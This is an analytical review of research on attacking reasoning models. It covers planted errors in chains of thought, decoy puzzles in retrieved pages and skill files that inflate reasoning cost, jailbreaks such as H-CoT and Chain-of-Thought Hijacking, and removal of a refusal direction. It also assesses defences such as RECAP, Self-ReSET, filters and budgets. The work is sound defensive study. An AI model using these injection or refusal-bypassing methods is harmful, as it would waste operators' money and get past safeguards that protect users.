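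The model had the right numbers but still produced a false sum that matched the stated result. Cui and colleagues think models are so confident in a result they are given that they check it only briefly. On three word problems, R1 took 74 to 150 seconds without the tampered working and 14 to 18 seconds with it. A proper check should take longer than solving the problem, because the model has to find its own answer and then compare it with the given one.

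A model may also repeat a tampered result out of habit, since the result at the end of its reasoning is normally the one it gives as its answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) cut off models' reasoning just after a candidate answer and asked for a final response. Fewer than 0.5% of the responses gave a different answer. Copying a stated number is also easier for a language model than adding two 12-digit or 15-digit numbers. There is no obvious reason why a model that has learned to rely on its stated results would treat a tampered one differently.

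Cui and colleagues tried three defences on word problems with one changed digit. They warned the model that the earlier thought might be wrong, told it outright that the thought was wrong, or told it outright and also made its reply begin by rejecting the thought. On their scale, 0.50 means the model never adopted the false digit and 1.00 means it always did.

| Model | No warning | "May be wrong" | "Is wrong" | Reply begins with a rejection |
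|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Kimi k1.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Not tested |
| Doubao | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Not tested |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Kimi and Doubao kept the false digit even after the researchers told them it was wrong. There were only six word problems, though, and R1 often stopped without answering, so the scores show that the failure happens but are weak evidence of how often. The models are also from early 2025. In the separate arithmetic tests, models generally noticed the tampering more often when more digits were changed, as the 9,026 example would suggest.

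### Does "wait" mark a real check?

A planted error could survive many apparent checks if models often write "wait" and then confirm the answer they already had. Kang and colleagues measured how often reflection changes an answer. They collected 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, and used another model to find every candidate answer in them. They counted everything after the first candidate as reflection.

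More than 90% of the reflections repeated the previous answer. In most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

These figures understate how well reflection works. On the easier sets, most first answers were already right, and confirming a right answer is the correct result. If reflection raises a model's accuracy from 80% to 82%, it has fixed a tenth of the errors. The figures also leave out mistakes the model caught before giving its first answer. Still, fixing a small share of errors is poor protection against an attacker who plants one.

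Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, looked at whether the model uses a check after writing it. In one example, they altered the numbers in the earlier working, left a correct self-check in place and asked for the answer. The model ignored the check and followed the altered numbers. They score each step $s$ by how much altering it changes the model's confidence in its original answer, once with the earlier steps intact and once with those steps altered too:

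$\mathrm{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}(s)| + |\Delta_{\text{altered}}(s)|\right)$

On a standard mathematics benchmark, more than 30% of the steps in Kimi-K2.6's reasoning scored 0.005 or less, meaning an average change of at most half a percentage point. For Qwen3.6-35B, the share was nearly 60%. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks. Zhao and colleagues could also adjust a model's internal state at a check it had ignored, making it use the right answer already in the text and correct its error.

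Other evidence suggests that many expressions of doubt are genuine. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read the current answer of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b from their internal states as they reasoned. On easy questions the probes could often find the final answer almost from the start, long before the text revealed it, while on hard ones the answer emerged gradually. Backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in responses where the model's internal answer shifted considerably, but results were mixed on whether the shift came at the same moment as the words. So a "wait" is a reasonable sign that the model was unsure at some point in the response, but not that it is checking anything when it writes the word.

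Models may detect more errors than they correct. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained similar probes to predict whether an intermediate answer was correct. The probes generally scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing, and above 0.9 in the best case. They had some success even before the model had written the answer. Stopping the reasoning once a probe indicated that an answer was correct saved up to 24% of the tokens without losing accuracy, so the models were not making full use of the information they had about whether their answers were correct.

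A developer might use such a probe to flag a planted result, but these probes were trained on models' ordinary mistakes, not on tampering. One trained on school mathematics scored only 0.56 on logic puzzles.

### Who can write in the reasoning?

Most of the recovery experiments require inserting text into the model's reasoning. Yang and colleagues couldn't run theirs on OpenAI's o1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet because the companies don't give outsiders that access. Tsui found that users can't even write the start of the visible reply on most closed models, although they can on a few. The figures from open models therefore apply most directly to people who run the weights themselves.

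Cui and colleagues' attack needs no such access because the tampered working arrives in an ordinary message, so they could test it on o1 and o3-mini. Yang and colleagues point out that hosted models search the web and run code while they reason, so text from a hostile page can enter the middle of a chain of thought. That text normally carries a tool label, unlike the planted thoughts in their experiment, so their results would apply to it only to the extent that the model ignores the label.

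### Training on flawed openings

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model for its final answer, after reasoning that the model began itself, so the model gets little practice at recovering from a bad start that someone else wrote. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) made models continue from the first 200 words of a small, unsafe model's reasoning. The share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 72% to 35% in a 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, and from 95% to 77% in Qwen3-4B, which was trained differently.

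Their remedy, RECAP, gives the model that missing practice:

1. Collect flawed reasoning from other models. For harmful requests, it argues for helping. For harmless requests, it argues for refusing.
2. Put this reasoning at the start of the model's own reasoning in half of the safety-related training examples, and leave the other half alone.
3. Let the model continue, and reward it only if the final response is right. A model that follows the flawed opening will usually lose the reward.
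4. Update the model only on the tokens it wrote itself, so that it does not learn to produce the flawed openings.

Using bad reasoning in both directions keeps the model from learning simply to refuse. The table compares an 8-billion-parameter R1-Distill model trained with RECAP to the same model trained with the same reinforcement learning but without flawed openings. Higher is better in every row.

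| Test | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 57.8 | 96.8 | 99.7 |
| Harmful requests with a flawed opening | 45.1 | 79.2 | 98.7 |
| WildJailbreak (jailbreaks) | 24.4 | 72.9 | 88.8 |
| Fortress (jailbreaks) | 60.8 | 68.9 | 86.8 |
| Helpfulness on harmless requests that look harmful | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 81.0 | 82.2 | 83.6 |

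The gain in the second row is the least surprising, because RECAP trains for that situation. The two jailbreak rows matter more for hosted models, since those attacks come through the user's message and nobody edits the reasoning directly. The training evidently carried over to these attacks. RECAP also used about as many tokens per response as ordinary reinforcement learning, so its extra computation is mainly in training.

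Peng and colleagues then tried attacks designed to defeat the RECAP-trained model. When they replaced all of its reasoning with unsafe reasoning, 98% of its responses were still safe, compared with 70% after ordinary training. They also repeatedly told the model to start over and reinserted the flawed opening. After three rounds, 97% of its responses were safe, again compared with 70%. Three types of jailbreak that were absent from training worked more often. RECAP raised the share of safe responses to these from 52–71% to 79–88%, depending on the attack, so at least 12% of attempts still succeeded.

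When every harmful request in training came with a flawed opening to the model's reasoning, the model became less safe than when only a moderate share did, apparently because it never practised starting well by itself. Training with safe openings worked worse than training with no openings, since the model could earn the reward just by following them.

### Training on the model's own mistakes

RECAP's flawed openings come from other models and stay the same throughout training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-ReSET* that these openings miss many of the mistakes a model makes itself, which also change as it learns. In their method, a second model called a guard reads the trained model's reasoning and marks the point where it becomes unsafe. The program cuts the reasoning there, stores it, later makes the model continue from that point and rewards a safe response. The store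 holds only 256 examples and discards the oldest, so the model always practises on recent failures.

The researchers compared the methods on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. These are the shares of safe responses on two sets of jailbreaks:

| Model and test | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, WildJailbreak | 70.5% | 74.9% | 91.3% |
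| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Fortress | 66.4% | 69.5% | 82.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, WildJailbreak | 87.8% | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Fortress | 74.2% | 81.5% | 87.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, WildJailbreak | 82.8% | 80.2% | 95.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, Fortress | 62.7% | 62.5% | 77.2% |

RECAP looks much weaker here than in its own paper, and on Qwen3-8B it did no better than ordinary training. Its code was not yet public, so *Self-ReSET* rebuilt it from the description and used different training data, and this version may not have been the best possible. Self-ReSET's lead is limited to jailbreaks. On plain harmful requests, the methods performed similarly and Self-ReSET was sometimes behind. Self-ReSET left mathematical ability roughly unchanged and did not make the models much more likely to refuse harmless requests.

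Models recovered less often when the researchers made them continue from longer stretches of unsafe reasoning. The Qwen-7B model trained with Self-ReSET gave a safe response 74.8% of the time after 50 tokens of unsafe reasoning, but only 39.7% of the time after the complete unsafe reasoning. With RECAP, the rates were 38.9% and 14.5%. Qwen3-8B trained with Self-ReSET declined much less, from 87.7% to 81.1%. This test again requires direct access to the reasoning.

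An attack called H-CoT hides a harmful request within reasoning that seems harmless and gradually plays down the harm. Before training, neither of the two R1-Distill models gave any safe responses. Training with Self-ReSET raised the rate of safe responses to 23.5% for the Qwen model and 37% for the Llama model, compared with 2% and 10.5% for RECAP. Even after Self-ReSET training, most of the attacks still worked on both models.

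One training run takes about 150 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, which is modest, but the method depends on how well the guard detects unsafe reasoning. In a check on 2,935 pieces of reasoning, with GPT-4o as the judge, 94% of those the guard marked as unsafe were unsafe, but the guard missed 904 others, about a third of all the unsafe ones. The model gets no practice at recovering from reasoning that the guard lets through. If the guard mostly misses subtle cases, this lack of practice could help explain why H-CoT remained so effective.

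## What happens when an attacker makes a model think too long or too little?

Besides planting errors in a model's reasoning, an attacker can change how much the model reasons. Too much reasoning wastes time and money, and too little can end a self-check before the model has found anything. Most of the research is on overthinking attacks, which lengthen the reasoning.

### Why outside text can set the length

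A reasoning model has no fixed amount of thinking to do. It writes tokens until it produces a marker that ends the reasoning, or until it hits a limit. If $r_i$ is the $i$-th reasoning token, the length is

$T = \min\{i : r_i = \text{end marker}\}$

The end marker depends on the input, like every other token, so anyone who writes part of the input has some influence over $T$. Developers want $T$ to vary with the input so that the model doesn't use 20,000 tokens to answer a greeting.

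*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "latency attack" for any attempt to make a system slower or more expensive to run. Denial-of-service attacks usually flood a server with requests, and operators respond by limiting how many they accept. Those limits often don't stop a latency attack, because it can use a single normal-looking request that causes an unusual amount of computation. If the answer is still correct, checks on answer quality won't catch the attack either.

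### Decoy problems

Kumar, Roh and colleagues developed the best-known attack of this kind in *OVERTHINK* (2025). The attacker hides a decoy problem, such as a puzzle, in a source that an application will retrieve for its users. The model works through the decoy in its reasoning and then answers the user's question as usual. The attacker must be able to edit the source and query the target model or a similar one.

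Let $q$ be the user's question, $z$ the clean source and $z^*$ the altered one. If $R$ is the number of reasoning tokens and $y$ and $y^*$ are the answers with each source, the attacker wants to

$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[R(q, z^*)] \quad \text{while keeping } y^* \approx y$

The second condition exists because users might report a wrong answer but rarely see the reasoning. Many users also pay a flat fee or nothing, so whoever runs the application pays the extra cost.

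In a 2026 revision of the paper, Kumar and colleagues tested nine models on three sets of questions. FreshQA has factual questions, which they paired with long Wikipedia articles. SQuAD has questions about short Wikipedia passages. MuSR has reasoning problems based on stories, including murder mysteries. They report increases in reasoning of up to 13 times on FreshQA, 46 times on SQuAD and 12 times on MuSR. The results for OpenAI's o1 help to explain why these figures differ so much:

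| Questions | Reasoning tokens, clean source | Reasoning tokens, with decoy | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 160 | 7,440 | 46× |
| FreshQA | 570 | 7,150 | 13× |
| MuSR: finding objects | 720 | 7,320 | 10× |
| MuSR: assigning people to tasks | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6× |
| MuSR: murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6× |

The decoy added between 6,300 and 7,300 tokens every time. SQuAD has the largest multiple mainly because its questions need little reasoning without the decoy. The number of added tokens is therefore a better measure of the attack than the multiple.

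The answers mostly stayed correct, but on the murder mysteries, accuracy fell for eight of the nine models, and the average went from about 69% to 63%. Each result on these problems seems to be based on around 50 questions, so the change for any one model could be chance. Still, a long decoy may also reduce accuracy somewhat when the real task is difficult.

Kumar and colleagues chose their decoys by measuring how many tokens o1, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 used on different problems. The models used an average of 21,080 tokens on Sudoku puzzles and 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, which only a few gifted students can solve. They used only 1,464 on a set of quantum physics problems.

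How long a model reasons seems to depend more on how many steps it can find to try than on how hard those steps are. In a Sudoku, a model can always try another digit, and it returns to an earlier choice whenever it reaches a contradiction. An olympiad problem usually needs an idea, and a model without one may run out of things to try and settle for a poor argument. This is bad for defenders, because a filter that looks for advanced material could let an ordinary Sudoku through.

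The decoy also has to get past the source check, since solving it means following an instruction, or at least a suggestion, from an outside document. Models sometimes caught the decoy. One noticed that a calculation had no place in a murder mystery and answered from the story alone. Some attackers avoid this by writing that the decoy must be solved to answer the question, much as Yin and colleagues' trained attacker presented its task as a required first step. In a test on GPT-5, the basic version of such a decoy increased reasoning 24-fold, compared with 6-fold for an unrelated decoy.

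### Images, coding agents and newer models

Decoys in pictures had a smaller effect. Kumar and colleagues asked simple questions about objects such as apples and cats, and supplied pictures that contained distracting tasks. Reasoning grew 2.7 times for Kimi K2.6, 2.2 times for GPT-5 and 1.5 times for Claude Sonnet 5.

The researchers also tested three coding agents, which write and run programs for a user. They put decoys in the code, in README files (which introduce a project) and in skill files (which tell an agent how to do a type of task). The decoys in skill files worked best. The agents' programs still passed every test.

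| Agent | Output tokens, clean | Output tokens, attacked skill file | Reasoning tokens, clean | Reasoning tokens, attacked skill file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 2,657 | 9,929 | 186 | 795 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.5) | 2,495 | 10,545 | 225 | 622 |
| OpenCode (Kimi K2.6) | 182 | 389 | 722 | 9,175 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that Claude Code is the most robust of the three agents, but this holds only for reasoning tokens. Its output grew 4.2 times, more than Codex's, because agents sometimes write a separate program to solve the decoy. An operator who watched only the reasoning would miss most of that growth.

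Newer models are not clearly safer. Under attack, Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, wrote about 3,900 reasoning tokens, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-5 wrote 3,610 on FreshQA, compared with 2,180 for the older o3-mini. Kumar and colleagues infer from this that models are becoming more vulnerable, but in their SQuAD results GPT-5 wrote fewer tokens than o3-mini, 2,940 compared with 4,900.

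Lowering the effort setting only partly helps. In a test on o1 with only five questions, the same kind of decoy raised reasoning from 345 to 4,940 tokens at low effort and from 806 to 10,176 at high effort. Low effort about halved the extra tokens, but the attack still made the reasoning about 14 times as long.

### What the extra tokens cost

Providers usually charge one price for input tokens and a higher one for output tokens, which include the reasoning. If $n_{\text{in}}$, $n_r$ and $n_a$ are the numbers of input, reasoning and answer tokens, a response costs

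$C = p_{\text{in}}\, n_{\text{in}} + p_{\text{out}}\,(n_r + n_a)$

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model's price as \$8 per million input tokens and \$40 per million output tokens. The table applies these prices to the average token counts that Kumar and colleagues measured on o1. The resulting costs are only illustrative, since Fable 5.2 would write a different number of tokens.

| | SQuAD, clean | SQuAD, with decoy | FreshQA, clean | FreshQA, with decoy |
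|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 155 | 493 | 7,265 | 7,603 |
| Reasoning tokens | 162 | 7,435 | 565 | 7,146 |
| Answer tokens | 32 | 44 | 73 | 68 |
| Cost per question | 0.9 cents | 30.3 cents | 8.4 cents | 34.9 cents |

The extra reasoning adds a similar cost on SQuAD and FreshQA, 27 to 29 cents per question. On SQuAD, where the model reasons 46 times as much, this makes the bill 34 times as large. The bill grows only about fourfold on FreshQA, where the model reasons 13 times as much, because the application was already paying for a long article. If 10,000 questions led the application to an altered page, it would pay about \$2,700 to \$2,900 extra. At the 3,900 tokens Fable 5 wrote under attack, the reasoning would cost about 16 cents per question.

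Gu and colleagues point out that the same increase in thinking time can be harmless in one system and serious in another, depending on how much time the system has to spare, whether delays build up and whether other users share its hardware. An assistant that sorts email overnight can take an extra minute without harm, but a customer waiting for a reply may leave.

### Longer reasoning and wrong answers

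Some attacks both lengthen the reasoning and make the answer wrong. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) added short sentences to mathematics problems without changing the questions. They call the method CatAttack, after a sentence about how much cats sleep. They used an automated search to find sentences that misled DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model without extended reasoning. They then kept three that could be added to any problem and tested them on 225.

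With these sentences, DeepSeek-R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, and that of a smaller model trained on R1's outputs rose to 8%, nearly three times its usual rate. However, the higher figures count a problem as failed if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer. A model with a 1.5% error rate that gets three independent tries would make at least one error

$1 - (1 - 0.015)^3 \approx 4.4\%$

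of the time, even if the added sentences did nothing. Real errors tend to recur on the same problems, so repeated tries probably add less than this. Even so, the headline figure says little about how harmful the sentences are.

R1's error rate varied by sentence. The sentence about cats had no effect, advice about saving money increased the rate by a factor of 1.7, and a question suggesting a wrong answer doubled it. The question is relevant to the problem, since it gives the model a false result to check its work against. Errors were so rare that a few problems could account for all of these differences.

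The effect on length was more common. Rajeev and colleagues found that responses grew to more than twice their original length in 16.2% of cases for R1, 9.9% for o1 and 32.5% for the smaller model. Some of that is ordinary variation between runs. Yang, Huang and colleagues provide better evidence that irrelevant material causes errors. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, they built problems with precisely controlled distractions. The distractions affected both the steps models chose and their arithmetic, and training on strong distractions made models more accurate.

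Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Overthink*, used problems that don't make sense. Their program mixed the conditions and questions of different mathematics problems, then kept the combinations that made a model reason longest. These are the average response lengths, in tokens, on problems based on MATH, a set of competition problems:

| Model | Original problems | Inconsistent problems | Increase |
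|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 355 | 8,817 | 25× |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,889 | 12,147 | 4.2× |
| OpenAI o3 | 416 | 1,618 | 3.9× |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 3,618 | 13,007 | 3.6× |

The paper's headline figure of 26.1 times is based on R1's longest responses, and the other three models were far less affected. The search also used only ten problems at a time, so the averages are rough. But an attacker doesn't need much access, because problems that Wang and colleagues developed on a small open model also lengthened the responses of all four larger ones, by 2.3 to 8.1 times on a set of simpler problems.

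Wang and colleagues measured the length of responses rather than errors, and an inconsistent problem may have no right answer. The best response is to say that the problem doesn't make sense. The long responses instead contained many reconsiderations and contradictions. The self-check seems to have detected that something was wrong, but the model kept reasoning. Kang and colleagues found that most reflection repeats the previous answer. This suggests a similar weakness, since in both cases the model keeps checking after the checks have stopped helping.

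Kumar and colleagues argue that a consistency check could easily catch such garbled problems. A decoy Sudoku would pass the same check because it is a valid problem, even though it doesn't belong where it appears. *BadThink* (2025) shows that an attacker who can tamper with a model's training can also plant a trigger that sets off overthinking.

### Thinking too little

Zaremba and colleagues also tested the opposite attack, which they call "think less". Red-teamers found a prompt that made models reason more briefly, and the researchers combined it with 64 worked examples of the behaviour the attacker wanted. The examples alone could already mislead a model that did little reasoning, but the combination worked better. It was highly effective against o1-mini, whose reasoning it shortened considerably, but much less effective against the larger o1-preview.

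This attack threatens the main benefit of inference-time compute, because a high effort setting can't protect a model if an attacker makes it reason only briefly. Zaremba and colleagues therefore checked whether their other attacks also worked by shortening the reasoning. In most cases, those attacks left its length about the same, and some made it longer, so higher effort could still help against most of the attacks they tried. A monitor can also easily flag unusually short reasoning, but it would need to know roughly how much reasoning each task requires, because many simple requests need little.

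### Why long reasoning can be a bad sign

Zaremba and colleagues found that higher effort settings usually made attacks less successful. But at every setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the longest 5% of responses than in responses of median length. The researchers call this "nerd sniping", a joking term for distracting someone with an irresistible problem. The models in these cases seemed to be stuck in unproductive loops.

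The two results are compatible. Suppose attacks succeed 20% of the time at low effort and 10% at high effort. At high effort, the longest 5% of cases could have a success rate of 30% and still contribute only 1.5 percentage points to the total of 10%. More effort would help on average, even though the very longest cases were the most dangerous. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

The researchers chose the effort setting, so comparing settings shows what extra effort does. Within a setting, the length of the reasoning depends on how the model reacts to each case. A confusing attack might lengthen the reasoning and also succeed more often, without the length causing the success.

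So the 5% result doesn't clearly show that an attacker could make a model less safe just by making it think longer. Zaremba and colleagues present deliberate nerd sniping as a possible strategy and have some direct evidence for it. Their automated attacker sometimes discovered a distraction attack by itself, and the target then used an abnormally large amount of computation. Whether long but harmless reasoning also weakens a model's tendency to refuse is a separate question. For a defender, this means that a long chain of thought is not evidence that the model checked itself carefully.

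### Removing or rewriting the decoy

The planted text can get past defences that look for attacks and unsafe content. Kumar and colleagues tried three such detectors, Lakera, GA Guard and Llama Guard, and none flagged the decoys. This is unsurprising, because a puzzle contains nothing harmful and the attacker wants the user to get a normal answer.

They also had another model, GPT-4o, filter the retrieved text for relevance to the question. In early tests on FreshQA, this brought o1's reasoning back to its normal length or shorter, and every answer was still correct. Those tests used only five questions, though, and o1 may have known the answers without the articles.

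The filter did much worse on MuSR, where the answer depends on details in the story. It removed the extra reasoning caused by decoys tied to the story, but accuracy fell from 60% to 30% or 40% (the paper gives both figures). With unrelated decoys, reasoning was still about six times as long as normal and accuracy fell to zero, apparently because the filter had kept the decoy puzzle and removed the story. These accuracy figures are shaky, because the attack supposedly raised accuracy from 60% to 100% when there was no defence. Still, filtering a mystery is difficult, because the filter has to understand the story fairly well to identify which details are clues.

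Paraphrasing, in which another model rewrites the source before the reasoning model sees it, was less predictable. The results below are reasoning lengths as multiples of the normal length:

| Decoy | FreshQA, after paraphrasing | MuSR, after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Tied to the source | 0.7× | 1.5× |
| Unrelated to the source | 9.9× | 0.5× |

Paraphrasing failed against unrelated decoys in one test and stopped them completely in the other. A reworded puzzle is still a puzzle, so paraphrasing probably helps only when it happens to drop or damage the puzzle, which an operator couldn't rely on. The filter and the paraphraser also have to read the attacker's text themselves, and running them costs money on every request, including the great majority that contain no attack.

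Kumar and colleagues also proposed caching, which means storing answers and reusing them for the same or similar questions, but did not measure how well it works. If a thousand people asked the same question about an altered page, the application would pay for the decoy once instead of a thousand times. Caching would suit a popular help page but do little for a coding agent or an email assistant, whose tasks rarely repeat. If the attack had made the stored answer wrong, everyone who asked would also receive that wrong answer.

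### Limits on length and time

A limit on reasoning is the only one of these defences that doesn't depend on recognising the attack. Gu and colleagues call it a work budget, and they stress that it has to apply to the stage that uses the most compute. A limit on the length of the visible answer would not stop a decoy, because the model has already done the reasoning by the time it starts to answer.

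Existing limits are too high to prevent much waste. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a maximum of 128,000 output tokens and a standard price of \$50 per million, so the output of one response could cost up to \$6.40. That maximum allows far more reasoning than any of the decoys here produced, and an agent can make many calls for one task.

A tighter limit would work well for some applications. A cap of 2,000 reasoning tokens would be more than enough for the SQuAD questions, and the reasoning in an attacked response would cost at most 8 cents at Fable 5.2's price. The same cap would be far too low for a mathematics assistant, which can need ten times as many tokens for one contest problem. *OTora* (2026), which covers attacks on agents, describes the same trade-off for limits on reasoning tokens, time and the number of tool calls. It adds that an attacker can stay under a limit on each step by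 making the agent take more steps, so an agent also needs a limit on the whole task.

Asking the model to be brief is gentler but less effective. *Chatter Attack* (2026) tested two prompts that ask for concise reasoning and one change to how the model generates text. All three reduced the extra length and cost but did not eliminate them.

A better limit would vary with the task. Kumar and colleagues suggest estimating the necessary effort from the user's question alone, since the attacker can't edit it. For example, answering "When did this museum open?" takes little reasoning, whatever the museum's website contains. The approach is less useful when the document determines the difficulty, as in a contract review.

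Developers who control the model can also try to detect bad reasoning as it happens. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, trained a classifier to distinguish useful reflection from excessive reflection and endless loops. It uses the model's attention, including how much goes to the original prompt and how much to the model's own text. Warning signs appeared before the repetition started. Adjusting the attention at that point reduced the share of responses that looped by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models, with little effect on normal tasks. This method may be less useful against decoys, because a model solving a decoy Sudoku makes steady progress on the wrong problem without looping.

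The application also needs a rule for what happens when the model reaches its reasoning limit. Suppose the stationery shop's newsletter contains a long puzzle as well as a request to file it under "today". If the application cuts off the reasoning and requires a label, the assistant may have used all its allowed reasoning on the puzzle without checking where the request came from. The limit would then have allowed an attack that wastes reasoning to prevent that check as well. Zaremba and colleagues mention a similar risk, that an attacker could use up a model's computation on matters unrelated to its rules.

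The application could instead leave the email unsorted and tell the user, or run the source check first with its own budget. Leaving the email unsorted is safer than guessing, but it lets an attacker block the task, which is a minor problem for a newsletter but a serious one for a message about a deadline. Running the source check first avoids this problem if the check is short, but every email then takes more processing.

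## Does long reasoning weaken a refusal?

A decoy puzzle makes a model slower and more expensive to run, but the answer usually stays correct. It might do more harm when paired with a request the model should refuse. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, proposed that long harmless reasoning draws a model's attention away from a harmful request and weakens the internal signal behind refusal. They call this refusal dilution. If they are right, an attacker can weaken a self-check just by giving the model enough harmless reasoning to do, without forging a thought or supplying a false rule.

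### From a pilot to an attack

Zhao and colleagues first gave s1-32B, an open reasoning model, 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark and varied how much it reasoned. In the minimal condition, they cut its reasoning to a short placeholder. In the natural condition, they let it reason as usual. In the extended condition, the prompt encouraged it to reason step by step for longer.

| | Minimal reasoning | Natural reasoning | Extended reasoning |
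|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests the model complied with | 27% | 51% | 80% |

The differences are large, but the extended condition changed the prompt as well as the length of the reasoning, and asking for thorough work may itself make a model more inclined to help. The pilot also doesn't seem to have included any harmless puzzle. The extra reasoning was presumably about the harmful request, so the pilot is odd evidence that harmless material crowds out the request.

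The attack gets a model to work through a long, harmless puzzle before it deals with the harmful request. On 100 HarmBench requests, it succeeded 99% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94% against o4-mini, 100% against Grok 3 Mini and 94% against Claude 4 Sonnet. For comparison, Zhao and colleagues reran three earlier attacks on reasoning models, which succeeded between 5% and 69% of the time. The researchers told the developers of all four models about the attack before publishing, so newer models may resist it better.

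### The refusal direction

Success rates can't explain why the attack works, so Zhao and colleagues looked inside Qwen3-14B, an open model with 40 layers. Arditi and colleagues had found in 2024 that refusal in ordinary chat models depends largely on a single direction among the model's hidden states. To find this refusal direction, researchers average the hidden states for a set of harmful requests and subtract the average for a set of harmless ones:

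$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad v = \dfrac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}$

The refusal component of any hidden state $h$ is its projection onto that direction:

$R = h \cdot v$

Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers instead of thousands, and $v$ were (0.6, 0.8). A token with the state (5, 10) would have a refusal component of 11, and one with the state (5, 0) would have a component of 3. The first state is further along the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

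When Zhao and colleagues removed the direction $v$ from the model's hidden states, replacing each state $h$ with $h - (h \cdot v)v$, compliance with harmful requests rose from 11% to 91%. When they added the direction while the model handled harmless requests, compliance fell from 94% to 1%. The direction therefore has a strong causal effect on refusal in this model.

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) removed a refusal direction from four open reasoning models. All four then complied with harmful requests more often, but the effect was less reliable than in models without reasoning, and the models typically lost 5% to 30% of their performance on ordinary reasoning tests. The refusal component is therefore a useful but probably incomplete measure of how ready a model is to refuse.

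### The signal as reasoning grows

Zhao and colleagues put the same puzzle before every request and had Qwen3-14B reason about it for 47,000 tokens. They made shorter versions of this reasoning, down to 1,000 tokens, by removing tokens from the middle, and measured the refusal component at the last token of each version. The component shrank as the reasoning grew when the request was harmful, mainly in the later layers, but hardly changed when the request was harmless. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b showed a similar but weaker pattern between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens.

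This is the best evidence for refusal dilution, because the request and the puzzle stayed the same while the length of the reasoning changed. However, the researchers measured the refusal signal at the end of the puzzle reasoning, before the model started reasoning about the request. The signal might well be weak at that point and recover when the model turns to the request. The researchers also didn't measure whether the model went on to refuse in this experiment, so we don't know if the drop was large enough to change an answer.

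Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to attention. A model has a fixed amount of attention to divide among all earlier tokens. If $E_H$, $E_P$ and $E_Y$ are the total raw weights on the harmful request, the puzzle in the prompt and the reasoning so far, the request's share is

$\dfrac{E_H}{E_H + E_P + E_Y}$

Longer reasoning increases $E_Y$, so the request's share of attention falls unless the model gives the request more weight to compensate. With equal weight on every token, a 50-token request would receive 5% of the attention in a context of 1,000 tokens and about 0.1% in one of 47,000.

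However, Zhao and colleagues measured the attention on the request divided by the attention on the puzzle prompt. This ratio fell from 0.190 to 0.158 as the reasoning grew from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens. In the formula, the ratio is $E_H / E_P$. $E_Y$ cancels out, so adding reasoning tokens would not by itself change the ratio. The drop suggests that the model came to attend less to the request relative to the puzzle, perhaps because it had been working on the puzzle. This could still weaken a refusal, but the effect would depend on the content of the reasoning as well as its length.

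The researchers also switched off some of the attention heads (the components that direct attention) whose ratio fell most with length. The refusal component weakened more than when they switched off heads at random, so these heads help maintain the signal. This doesn't show that long reasoning weakens the signal through them. A more direct test would be to restore those heads' attention to the request during long reasoning and check whether the model refuses again.

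### Is length responsible?

The attack's puzzle lengthens the reasoning, but it also makes the harmful request look like part of a demanding, legitimate task. An automated attacker also revised each prompt according to how the target responded, favouring prompts that produced both compliance and long reasoning. Successful prompts would therefore tend to come with long reasoning even if the length did not contribute to their success.

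Revision also gives the attacker more than one try at each request, so the success rate can be near 100% even if the effect on each attempt is fairly modest.

Zhao and colleagues' own test on GPT-5-mini makes reasoning length look less important. The attack succeeded 72% of the time at minimal reasoning effort, 76% at low effort and 68% at high effort. With 50 requests, the highest and lowest rates are only four requests apart. If longer reasoning were the main cause of the attack's success, we would expect the rate to rise with effort.

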